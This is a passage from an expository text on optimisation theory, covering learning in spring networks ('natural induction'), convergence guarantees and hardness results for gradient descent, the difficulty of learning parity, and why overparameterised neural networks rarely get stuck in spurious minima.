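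So agents who only try to do as well as they can in their current relationships also train their network. The paper concludes that such groups can find more efficient arrangements for the same reasons that a learning Hopfield network can. But only the agents' payoffs under the changed weights are certain to rise. Whether the group does better by its original payoffs depends on the same conditions as before, including slow learning and a varied sample of settled states.

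*Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (Woodward, Froese and Ikegami, 2014) applies the procedure to a more realistic model of neurons, which build up charge and fire in brief pulses. The timing of a pulse represents the unit's value, with the earliest possible pulse standing for 1 and the latest for 0. Woodward and colleagues report that learning and interruptions together improve coordination in this network too. However, the model relies on two extra timing neurons outside the network, and they say it is unclear how far the process operates in real brains.

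Real systems are also unlikely to restart every unit at once. In Weber and colleagues' work on satisfiability, the network reached the lowest energy in far fewer rounds with partial resets than with full ones. That is encouraging for biology, but successive settled states may resemble one another after partial resets, so the network would learn from a less varied sample.

### Networks of springs

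In all these cases, someone built the learning rule into the model or gave the agents an interest in changing their relationships. Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, asked whether ordinary physics could do the job instead. They simulated masses on a flat surface, joined by springs that slowly give way under stress. The energy stored in the springs is

V = ½ Σ k (r − l)²

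where r is the distance between two masses, l is the natural length of the spring between them, and k is its stiffness. The masses quickly move to positions that lower V. The springs, meanwhile, slowly change length:

rate of change of l = (k/γ) · (r − l)

The large constant γ makes this change slow. The natural length of a stretched spring increases and that of a compressed spring decreases, so this process also lowers V. The positions correspond to the units in a Hopfield network, and the natural lengths to the weights. Hebb's rule also lowers the energy of the current state, because it changes wᵢⱼ in proportion to sᵢsⱼ. Occasional shocks that scatter the masses serve as the restarts.

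Buckley and colleagues left a network of 15 masses in one resting state until its springs had deformed. More than 98% of random starts then led back to that state, which showed that the springs can store a memory.

They then subjected a network of 300 masses to repeated shocks. Starting from the positions the deformed network had reached, they restored the original springs, let the masses settle again and measured the energy. They compared the logarithms of the energies, which were closer to a normal distribution. In eight of ten runs, the result was more than three standard deviations below the original network's mean, and the median run was 3.4 below. If the logarithms are normally distributed, the original network would get a result at least that low about once in 3,000 random starts.

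In another version, the springs that defined the problem were perfectly elastic, and a separate set of weaker springs learned. When the shocks stopped, the learning springs gradually relaxed until they exerted no force, leaving the masses in an arrangement where the problem springs alone had low energy. Eight of ten runs again ended more than three standard deviations below the mean.

The last experiment restricted the masses to behave like units with two values, and tested the system on an NP-hard problem equivalent to dividing a network in two. Eight of ten runs ended more than four standard deviations from the mean, which corresponds to about one random start in 30,000. As in the earlier work, the baseline was the same system without learning.

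Buckley and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these results. Their problems consist of pairwise constraints, which suit a system that learns pairwise relationships, and they say it is easy to construct problems that the process cannot solve. The shocks must be rare enough for the masses to settle and frequent enough to provide a varied sample before the springs deform. All the simulations used heavy damping, so they do not show what happens when the masses keep oscillating. Buckley and colleagues also did not test asymmetric interactions or problems with hidden variables.

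### A second source of adaptation?

Buckley and colleagues call this process natural induction, because the network generalises from the states it has visited to ones it has not. They present it as a source of adaptation distinct from natural selection, and oppose the view that only selection could produce adaptation without a designer. The best-known statement of that view is the biologist Richard Dawkins's "universal Darwinism", which extends it to life on any planet.

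Brains and learning software also adapt, but they are weak counterexamples because natural selection produced brains and engineers produced the software. This objection doesn't apply to the springs, because giving way under stress is a common property of materials and nothing in the simulation reproduces or competes to survive.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as adaptation. Buckley and colleagues define it as an ability to solve problems that goes beyond reaching the nearest local minimum and improves with experience. By that standard, the deforming springs adapt, but a ball rolling downhill and a population that merely climbs to the nearest fitness peak do not. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that slowly cooling metal also reaches states better than the nearest local minimum, so the definition needs the requirement to improve with experience to exclude it.

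But the springs do not refute the separate claim that selection is the only known cause of increased fitness, because fitness concerns survival and reproduction, and springs do neither. Natural induction lowers the stress between the parts of a system under its original constraints. In a living thing, lower stress might help survival, make no difference or do harm. Challenging the claim about fitness would require a case in which an organism's parts settled into an arrangement that helped it leave more descendants, and in which selection had produced neither the arrangement nor the ability to find it.

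Natural selection and natural induction can also work together, which makes it harder to assign credit. In earlier models, selection acting on the connections in a gene network that controls development found better solutions than selection acting on each trait separately. Buckley and colleagues attribute the improvement to natural induction because it comes from the feedback between settling and learning. But it could also be credited to selection, which made every change to the connections, and these models can't be used to decide between the two explanations. The spring experiments are better evidence for a separate process because they involve no selection.

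Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, suggest that selection may sometimes act as a memory for adaptations that first arose through natural induction. They argue that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems meet the basic conditions for this process, because their connections give way under stress and they are occasionally disturbed. Natural induction is therefore possible in these systems, but showing that it produced a particular adaptation would take evidence from the system itself. Buckley and colleagues do not claim that the conditions are common, and they only speculate that natural induction may have played a role in the chemistry that preceded life.

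## What gradient descent is guaranteed to find, and what it cannot

A Hopfield network or a web of springs is sure to settle, but usually nothing guarantees that it settles in a good state. For gradient descent, the guarantees depend on how much the slope at one point reveals about the rest of the landscape. On some objectives, it is guaranteed to reach the global minimum at a known speed. On most, it is only guaranteed to reach a point where the slope is zero, and for some targets its steps contain almost no information about which way to go.

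### Landscapes with no bad stopping points

An objective is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A bowl is convex, but the earlier curve with two valleys is not, because a line from one valley floor to the other passes under the hill between them.

On a convex objective, every local minimum is global. If some distant point is lower than the current one, the straight line joining them on the graph slopes down towards it. The graph can't rise above that line, so the objective starts to fall as soon as we move towards the distant point, which means the current point isn't a local minimum. The same argument shows that every stationary point is a global minimum. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is a convex problem, so descent can solve it without passing up an immediate improvement or accepting a temporary increase in error.

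Gradient descent may still take a long time. On f(x) = x⁴, starting from x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches about 0.11 after 1,000 steps and 0.011 after 100,000. Each tenfold reduction in x takes about a hundred times as many steps. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) cites a proof by the mathematician Yurii Nesterov that, on some convex objectives, gradient descent can approach the best point arbitrarily slowly.

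The trouble with x⁴ is that its slope fades much faster than its height. A condition that prevents this appeared twice in 1963, in papers by Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, made it popular in machine learning. If f* is the lowest value of the objective, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires that, for some positive number m and at every point x,

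½ ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ m · (f(x) − f*)

The left side is half the sum of the squared slopes, and f(x) − f* is the excess, or how far f(x) is above the best possible value. The inequality therefore requires f to be steep wherever the excess is large. For x⁴, the left side is 8x⁶ and the excess is x⁴, so m can be at most 8x², which shrinks to zero near the minimum.

The proof that descent succeeds also needs the objective to be smooth, which means that the gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance. (L is a constant here, not the loss.) Smoothness limits how far the ground can curve up during a step:

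f(new) ≤ f(old) − η‖∇f‖² + ½Lη²‖∇f‖²

The middle term is the drop that the slope at the old point predicts, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. With a learning rate of η = 1/L, curvature can cancel at most half the predicted drop:

f(new) ≤ f(old) − ‖∇f‖² / (2L)

By the PL inequality, ‖∇f‖² is at least 2m times the excess. Substituting this and subtracting f* from both sides gives

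f(new) − f* ≤ (1 − m/L) · (f(old) − f*)

Each step therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess. If m/L is 0.01, the excess is at most 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and less than 0.005% after 1,000. Smaller learning rates η also work, and each step then multiplies the excess by at most 1 − ηm, according to the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023).

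This proof does not use convexity. Karimi and colleagues give the example f(x) = x² + 3 sin²(x), whose graph is a bowl with ripples. Between about x = 0.96 and x = 2.19 the curve bends downward, which a convex function never does, but its slope there stays above 1.5, so the ripple slows descent without stopping it. For this function m is 1/32 and L is 8, and the proof guarantees only that the excess will halve every 177 steps. Actual progress is much faster. Starting from x = 3 with a learning rate of 1/8, x comes within 0.02 of the minimum in eight steps.

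The curve with two valleys does not satisfy the PL inequality. At its spurious minimum near x = 1.35, the slope is zero but the curve is about 2.8 above its global minimum, and no positive m satisfies 0 ≥ 2.8m. If a function satisfies the inequality, every stationary point is a global minimum.

For smooth objectives and fixed step lengths, Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) proved in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* that the inequality is both necessary and sufficient for gradient descent to converge linearly to the optimal value, so no weaker condition can guarantee such convergence.

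In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) gathered the objections to the work they had published ten years earlier. The inequality is hard to check for a given function, and adding two functions that satisfy it may produce one that doesn't. The constant m may be so small that the guaranteed rate is useless. Recent results also show that smooth functions which satisfy the inequality everywhere are linear least-squares problems in distorted coordinates. In one of the paper's examples, the downhill direction can point away from the minimum and descent still gets there quickly, but the inequality does not hold on landscapes where descent can get stuck away from the global minimum.

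Their most serious objection is that the inequality cannot hold everywhere for a standard neural network, because the training loss has stationary points that are not global minima. Local versions of it can hold in the region that training passes through, and much of the theory of wide networks depends on finding such regions.

### Flat ground

Without the PL inequality, smoothness alone still gives a guarantee. While the length of the gradient exceeds some small number ε, each step with η = 1/L lowers the objective by at least ε²/(2L). The total drop can't exceed the initial excess, so the number of such steps is at most

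2L · (f(start) − f*) / ε²

With L = 1, an initial excess of 10 and ε = 0.01, descent finds a point with a gradient shorter than 0.01 within about 200,000 steps. This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) gives this as a reason gradient descent is so useful in problems with very many weights.

A small gradient is weak evidence of success, because it can occur near a global minimum, a spurious local minimum, or a saddle point, or on a plateau such as the flat ends of the tanh curve.

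Even this guarantee has been hard to extend to real networks, because their losses generally have no single L that works everywhere. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, proves a theorem that doesn't need one. It covers a broad family of networks trained on squared error, including one common form of the transformer, the design behind current language models. From almost every starting point, and for nearly all sufficiently small learning rates, descent reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point. The main structural requirement is a layer with more units than the number of training examples times the number of outputs per example. For a million examples with a thousand outputs each, that is over a billion units in one layer. This requirement is much milder than those in earlier theorems, and Wang notes that it may still be stricter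 than necessary.

Wang also proves that every stationary point is a global minimum outside an exceptional set of weights with zero volume. But descent can still converge to a set with zero volume. On the curve with two valleys, the point near x = 1.35 has zero length, yet descent leads to it from every start to the right of the hilltop. The result would guarantee that descent reaches a global minimum only if something also kept descent from approaching the exceptional set.

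### Getting past saddle points

Saddle points worried researchers because flat ground stops descent, and a landscape with many dimensions can have a great many saddles. The worry turns out to be mostly about time. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, illustrate the point with

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

This function has two equally good minima, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a saddle between them at (0, 0). One step of descent takes x to (1 − η)x and y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. If y starts at 0, it stays there while x shrinks, so descent ends at the saddle. If y starts at 0.001 and the learning rate η is 0.1, the cubic term hardly matters at first, and y grows by about 10% a step. It passes 0.5 at step 67 and then settles at 1. Starting a thousand times closer to the line y = 0 adds only about 72 steps.

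The bad starts lie on a line, which has no area, so a start chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of being on it. Lee and colleagues proved that this holds generally, provided that the objective is twice differentiable, the learning rate is below 1/L, the start is drawn from a continuous distribution, and the saddles are strict, meaning that the objective curves downwards in at least one direction. Close to such a saddle, the points from which descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, so they have zero volume. With a learning rate below 1/L, each point has exactly one predecessor, and the predecessors of a set of zero volume also have zero volume. This remains true when the predecessors from every number of steps back are combined, so descent almost surely doesn't converge to the saddle.

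The theorem covers only strict saddles, where the curvature is negative in at least one direction. It doesn't apply to f(x, y) = x²/2 + y³/3 at the origin, a stationary point where the curvature is positive in the x direction and zero in the y direction. Lower ground lies just beyond the origin, where y is negative, but a start with a small positive y moves towards the origin by ever shorter steps and never crosses it, so about half of nearby starts get stuck.

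Later work extended the result to other methods. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers several methods related to gradient descent, including some that adjust one block of weights at a time. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data.

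None of these results limits how long an escape may take. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function on which escaping takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, d, even from ordinary random starts. Descent passes d saddles in a row and leaves each along a different coordinate. While it is near one saddle, the coordinates along which it will later escape keep shrinking towards zero, so it arrives at each new saddle closer to the points from which it would never escape.

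A simplified calculation shows how quickly the total escape time grows. Suppose undoing one step of shrinking takes two steps of growth. If the first escape takes T steps, the second takes 2T, for a total of 3T. The third must undo all 3T steps of shrinking, so it takes 6T and the total becomes 9T. The total triples with each saddle, and by the twentieth it is more than a billion times T. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) gives an example of slow escape in only two dimensions.

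Small random pushes help descent escape saddles. Jin and colleagues studied a version of descent that moves the weights to a random nearby point whenever the gradient is small and it has not done so recently. The points around a saddle from which descent would stay stuck form a thin band, so a random push is very unlikely to land there. On Du and colleagues' function, the push also restores the coordinates that had been shrinking, so every escape takes about the same time.

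With these pushes, descent reaches a point with almost no slope and no strong downward curvature in any direction. Jin and colleagues proved that this takes about as many steps as reaching any point with almost no slope, apart from a factor that grows with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of weights. If nothing else about the problem changes, going from a thousand weights to a billion multiplies that factor by at most 81.

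A random push involves no foresight, because nothing checks whether it helps. It also can't replace an indirect strategy for getting out of a deep valley, since descent rolls back down afterward. If all the saddles are strict, descent with such pushes finds a local minimum. Du and colleagues list several problems in which every saddle is strict and every local minimum is global, including matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a table from the known ones. On these problems, a method that reliably escapes saddles reaches a global minimum.

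### What is hard for any method

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, showed that any fast algorithm, not just gradient descent, is very unlikely to always find the best weights, even for a tiny network. Their network has any number of inputs but only three units, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit every example in a given training set is NP-complete, so a fast method that always worked could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

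A unit with a threshold has no useful gradient. Blum and Rivest left open what happens with smoother units, but later researchers found similar results for them. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) lists proofs that training is NP-hard for several kinds of unit, and even for a single ReLU, a unit that outputs its total input if this is positive and zero otherwise. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that even getting close to the lowest squared error can be NP-hard.

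Fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs are probably even harder to train. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, proved that training them is as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Every problem in NP can be translated into a problem of this kind, but most experts expect that the reverse is false.

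These theorems concern the worst case over all training sets, where the task is to find the global minimum, or something near it, on a network of fixed size. They leave open whether descent does well on the data people actually use, and whether a larger network would make the same data easy to fit, as tends to happen in practice. Blum and Rivest took their result as a reason to look for a suitable network and input encoding.

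Finding a local minimum is also NP-hard in general, and in the worst case it is hard even to check whether a given point is one. This is consistent with the results on saddles from Lee and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, which assume that saddles are strict. The hard cases contain flat points where the curvature doesn't determine whether the point is a local minimum.

That leaves the weakest goal, finding a point where descent stops. On a bounded region such a point always exists, either a stationary point or a point on the edge where the boundary blocks further descent. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) establishes exactly how hard it is to find one, using two classes of problems that always have a solution. One is PLS, the class of local search problems, which includes finding a stable state of a Hopfield network. The other is PPAD, whose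 standard problem involves an enormous collection of one-way paths, with at most one arrow into and one arrow out of each location. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of any path or another start. Every path that starts must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but following the arrows may take exponentially long.

Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a stopping point for descent is as hard as any problem that belongs to both PLS and PPAD, even if the region is just a square. Their result also settled the status of a class called CLS, for continuous local search, which researchers had defined to capture problems like this one and widely believed to be smaller than the overlap of the other two. It is the same size:

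CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS

Given one hard problem from PLS and one from PPAD, a fast method for every problem in the overlap of the two classes would solve at least one of them. Most complexity theorists therefore doubt that such a method exists.

For practical training, the most important point about the theorem is that the hardness appears only when the required precision is exponentially fine. The earlier bound on the number of steps grows with 1/ε², which is 10,000 when ε is 0.01 and about 10⁶⁰ when ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At ordinary precision, gradient descent is fast in any number of dimensions. Fearnley and colleagues contrast this with problems where one learner minimises what another maximises, like the two opposed learners that circled the origin. Other researchers have proved that such problems are hard even at ordinary precision.

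### When the gradient carries almost no information

Gradient descent can also fail on a problem that another method solves easily, even when the network could represent the solution. In the standard example, parity, each input is a string of n bits, and the label depends on whether a secret subset of positions contains an odd number of ones. If we write each one as −1 and each zero as +1, the label h(x) is the product of the bits in the subset.

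Any two different subsets give labels that agree on exactly half of all inputs. A subset that is wrong in a single position therefore does no better than chance, and knowing how well one subset fits doesn't help judge another.

To see what this does to the gradient, let p(x) be the network's output and take half the average squared error as the loss. Its gradient is

∇(loss) = average of p(x)∇p(x) − average of h(x)∇p(x)

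Only the last term depends on the target. It measures how strongly the labels correlate with ∇p(x), the list of ways in which small changes to the weights would change the output. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and their parities are all uncorrelated with one another, so they have to share out a fixed total. If G² is the average squared length of ∇p(x), the squared lengths of the last term for all 2ⁿ targets add up to G². For a typical target, the length is therefore only about

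G / √(2ⁿ)

With 30 bits, this is about G/33,000. With 100 bits, it is about 10⁻¹⁵ G, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The gradient may be large, but it is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. Estimating it from N random examples adds an error of roughly G/√N, so the part that depends on the target becomes detectable only when N is about 2ⁿ, the number of possible inputs.

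Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved a result of this kind in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, and then trained networks on parity, where the task is to tell whether a hidden subset of n input bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Learning slowed as they lengthened the input, and at around 30 bits they saw no improvement over guessing in any reasonable time. Gradient descent fails here because it works from an average over many examples, in which the target's contribution nearly cancels out. Local minima are not the cause, and neither is network size, since a modest network can compute parity. The examples also contain enough information, because solving exact linear equations modulo 2 recovers the subset from little more than n of them.

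Learning is much easier if the secret subset is small. With 50 bits and a subset of three, there are only 19,600 possible subsets, so the typical signal is about G/140, which is large enough to detect with a reasonable number of examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn such sparse parities. The number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of the subset's size. Accuracy stays near chance for most of those steps, then rises suddenly.

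This looks as though training has stumbled on the answer by luck, but Barak and colleagues showed that the weights improve steadily beforehand. A single ReLU with five inputs is enough to show how. Suppose all its weights are 1, so it is active when most of the bits are +1, and the label is the product of bits 1 and 2. To raise the correlation between its output and the label, descent changes the weight on bit i in proportion to the average of

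h(x) · xᵢ, counted as zero when the unit is inactive

For bit 1 the product is x₁x₂x₁, which equals x₂, and its average over all 32 inputs is 3/16. By symmetry, the average for bit 2 is the same. For bit 3 the product is x₁x₂x₃, and the average is −1/16. So one step raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the three irrelevant ones, although the unit's output still predicts the label poorly. Accuracy jumps only after repeated steps have widened the gap between the weights enough for the network to use it. Every step is an ordinary downhill step that lowers the loss slightly, but the early improvements are too small to notice in the accuracy.

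Each bit added to the subset shrinks this early gap by a factor of roughly √n. Hidden progress therefore explains how gradient descent learns sparse parities, but it doesn't make parities over large subsets learnable.

### Targets that can be learned in stages

A product of many bits becomes far easier if the target also rewards its parts. Compare two targets:

x₁x₂x₃  and  x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three of the n bits, but in the sum, bit 1 correlates with the target on its own, so descent can find it first. That makes bit 2 detectable. If a unit has learned to be active only when x₁ = +1, the term x₁x₂ pushes its weight on bit 2 by the average of x₁x₂ · x₂, again counted as zero when the unit is inactive. This average is ½ for any n, whereas it would be zero if the unit ignored bit 1. Once the network responds to the first two bits, bit 3 becomes detectable in the same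 way.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) call this pattern a staircase. In *The Merged-Staircase Property*, they study when targets that depend on a few bits can be learned by a two-layer network from a number of examples proportional to n. Their condition is that the target's terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. In the setting they study, this condition is necessary and very nearly sufficient.

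They later generalised the condition to a number called the leap, the most new bits that any one term introduces when the terms are put in the best possible order. They conjectured, and proved for a restricted class of cases, that learning takes about n² steps if the leap is 1 or 2, and about n raised to the power of the leap if it is larger. With a thousand bits, a staircase of ten terms would take around a million steps, while the product of the same ten bits on its own would take around 10³⁰. In the cases they analysed, training moves from one saddle to the next, staying near each while the next group of bits slowly gains influence.

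This is close to Elster's account of what selection can and cannot do. A process without foresight can build something complicated if each part brings a net benefit as soon as it is added, given the parts already in place. When several parts are worthless until all of them are present, there are no intermediate improvements to guide the process.

People can sometimes supply the missing steps. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2025) split the parity of a secret subset into a series of products of two values each. They proved that gradient methods with limited precision need a great many updates to learn the task from the final answer alone. A simple transformer can learn it in a single gradient update if the intermediate products are also training targets and the network receives the correct earlier products as it computes each new one.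 But only someone who already knows the secret subset can supply those products.

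## Why wide networks rarely get stuck in training

The proofs that training is hard apply to networks of a fixed size. But engineers can choose the size, and usually choose an overparameterised network, which has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the training data. The extra weights usually make the search easier. A network with a single input shows why.

### A trap that extra units open

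Suppose the input x is +1 or −1, equally often, and the network has to learn |x|, so the right output is always 1. The network adds up n ReLU units, whose output is zero when their weighted input is negative:

output = ReLU(w₁x) + … + ReLU(wₙx)

A unit with a positive weight responds only to x = 1, and a unit with a negative weight only to x = −1. The network fits both inputs if its positive weights add up to 1 and its negative weights add up to −1.

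If two units both start with small positive weights, descent raises the weights until they add up to 1, which corrects the output for x = 1. The output for x = −1 is still 0, but neither unit responds to that input, so the slope is zero, no small change helps, and the network is stuck at a spurious minimum.

Adding a third unit with a weight of 0 leaves the output unchanged, but the wider network is no longer at a minimum. Moving the new weight slightly below zero makes the unit respond to x = −1 and reduces the error there.

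This does not remove every trap. Any larger number of positive weights that add up to 1 is just as stuck as two. But descent reaches such a state much less often when there are more units. If the weights start small and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, every unit keeps its sign, and the network gets stuck only if all n signs match. That has probability 2/2ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two units, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten.

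Extra units also connect the solutions. With two units, the only solutions are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and every path between them passes through states with a higher loss. With three units, the network can move from (1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1) by gradually shifting weight from the first unit to the second, while the loss stays at zero. Six such segments join all the solutions into a single loop. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, credit Şimşek and colleagues (2021) with analyzing how copied and interchangeable units produce such connected sets in larger networks. Descent can stop anywhere on such a set, though the network may behave differently on new data depending on where it stops.

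### Networks so wide that their weights barely move

One theory of wide networks starts from how little each weight has to change. Suppose a network has n units, divides each unit's contribution by √n, and needs to change its output by 1. Changing one weight then changes the output by roughly 1/√n times as much. If every weight moves by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, each contributes about 1/n, and the n contributions add up to about 1. With a million units, each weight moves by only about 0.001.

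Over such a short distance, the output is almost a straight-line function of the weights:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ denotes the starting weights. The squared error of a linear function is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum as long as the approximation holds.

The speed of training depends on the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018:

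K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

It measures how much a step that corrects the output for x′ also changes the output for x. Let e be the list of errors on all the training examples, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. One step of descent changes the errors to

e(new) ≈ e − ηKe

where K is now the table of kernel values for every pair of examples. If λ, the smallest eigenvalue of this table, is positive, then with a small enough learning rate each step multiplies the total size of the errors by at most 1 − ηλ. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with m = λ, restricted to the region around the starting point. For λ to be positive, the gradients of the different examples must be linearly independent, which requires at least as many weights as examples.

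This strong guarantee requires severe conditions. Wang notes that the required width is typically a high power of the number of examples and depends on the network's depth and how similar the examples are. The learning rate usually has to shrink in proportion as the width grows.

The theory also leaves out much of what makes neural networks useful. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) state in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that the network's features are essentially frozen in this limit. The network learns how to combine its units' initial responses, but the units hardly change what they respond to. Learning a staircase target in stages depends on such changes.

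### A cloud of units that can move

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport*, studied a limit in which the units do change. The network divides by n instead of √n:

output = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(θᵢ)

Here φ(θᵢ) is the response of a unit with input weights θᵢ and output weight wᵢ. Each unit has so little influence that its weights must change substantially to affect the result.

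As n grows, the units more closely resemble a continuous cloud spread over all possible settings of w and θ. The network's output is an average over this cloud, so mixing two clouds in equal parts averages their outputs. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore also convex in the cloud. This convexity would rule out traps if descent could mix clouds freely, but descent can only move each unit gradually from its current setting, so convexity alone does not rule them out.

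The rest of the argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the cloud settles in an arrangement that isn't the best one. By convexity, there must be some kind of unit that would lower the loss if the network had more of it. Under further conditions, such units occupy a region that they never leave, and inside it the square of each unit's output weight grows at a rate of at least some positive number 2c. If the cloud covered every possible setting at the start, some fraction p of the units is in that region. After a further time t, the average squared output weight over the whole cloud is at least

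2cpt

which grows without limit, so the cloud can't have settled after all. In the |x| network, units with negative weights play a similar role. While the output for x = −1 is too low, any such unit keeps growing.

Petit and colleagues extend this result, which mainly covered ReLU units and single-output networks with bounded units, whose response has an upper limit. Their version includes networks with several outputs, as well as GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU. It also applies to a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, if the number of attention heads goes to infinity. Petit and colleagues also correct part of the original proof for bounded units, but the correction requires an extra assumption.

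The conclusion depends on the cloud settling, which neither paper proves in general. If it does settle, it settles at a global minimum, but the argument gives no time limit, and p may be tiny. For networks of finite size, Petit and colleagues show that, if the infinite cloud settles, a wide enough network ends with a loss as close to the best possible as desired. The proof doesn't establish how wide the network must be, and it relies on technical conditions that are hard to check for real data.

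### What one or two extra units do

Teacher–student experiments can test much smaller widths. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can copy it exactly, so any local minimum with a loss above zero is spurious. An overparameterised student here is one with more units than the teacher, regardless of the number of training examples.

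Safran and Shamir proved in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) that a student network as wide as its teacher can have bad local minima even when the teacher's units point at right angles to each other. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, they used gradient descent to find a candidate point, then used a computer to calculate bounds on the slope and curvature that confirmed a true local minimum nearby.

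Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out what many of these traps look like. In the simplest, one student unit points roughly the opposite way to the teacher unit it should match. The formula for a ReLU shows what goes wrong:

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z

Reversing the unit's direction turns z into −z, so the first half stays correct but the second half has the wrong sign. The other units shift to compensate. Once they have, the slope is zero and the reversed unit no longer tends to turn back. Several units can be reversed at once, and the loss depends on how many are reversed.

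Huang and colleagues then counted how often training ends in each kind of trap. The teacher had 17 units at right angles, the output weights were fixed, and the loss was an exact average over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data played no part. They followed the path of gradient descent with vanishingly small steps from 10,000 random starts at each width:

| Reversed units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
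|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| One | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Two | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| Three | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| Four | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit eliminated the simplest trap completely but made the trap with four reversed units slightly more common. With two extra units, nearly every run succeeded. (At 18 units, the listed outcomes cover only 81% of the runs.)

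To see how the extra units help, Huang and colleagues added idle units to trapped students and nudged all the weights slightly at random. Students of the original width returned to the trap, while the wider ones moved away from it, much like the |x| network with its third unit. The traps that remain at 18 units are new arrangements in which the extra unit plays a part, rather than old traps with an idle unit attached.

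The exact size of the benefit is less certain. In a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum from 64.18% of starts with one extra unit and 77.50% with two. The main text does not explain why 77.50% is so far below 99.63%. Training the output weights as well gave 99.48%. All these figures are far above the 13% for equal width.

Restricting the weights can remove traps without making training succeed. Huang and colleagues also forced the student's units to stay at right angles and keep a fixed length. This removes the usual traps, because the other units can no longer change size to compensate for a reversed one. But training became so slow that it did not converge within 12 million steps.

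### Traps that exist at every width

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that extra units do not always remove every trap, although Huang and colleagues' results might suggest that enough of them would. Their teacher has two inputs and three ReLU units, pointing at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°, each with an output weight of 1. For this teacher, any student with three or more units has a spurious minimum.

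The construction starts with a bad local minimum for a student network with three units. It then splits one unit into several copies that point in the same direction and share its output weight. The network still computes the same function, and if the unit is suitably chosen, the new state is also a local minimum. Splitting a positive weight in the |x| network has the same effect.

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with three or more inputs, a spurious minimum cannot contain an idle unit, meaning one with an output weight of zero. If the network still makes errors, some change to the idle unit will reduce them. A wide network can therefore stay trapped only if all its units are in use, which can happen when some are copies of others.

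A change in design can succeed where extra width fails. A linear skip connection adds a weighted sum of the inputs directly to the output, bypassing the ReLU units. In the |x| network, this adds a term bx. If all the ReLU weights are positive, descent can now raise their total to 2 and lower b to −1, which gives the right answer for both inputs:

2 · ReLU(x) − x = |x|

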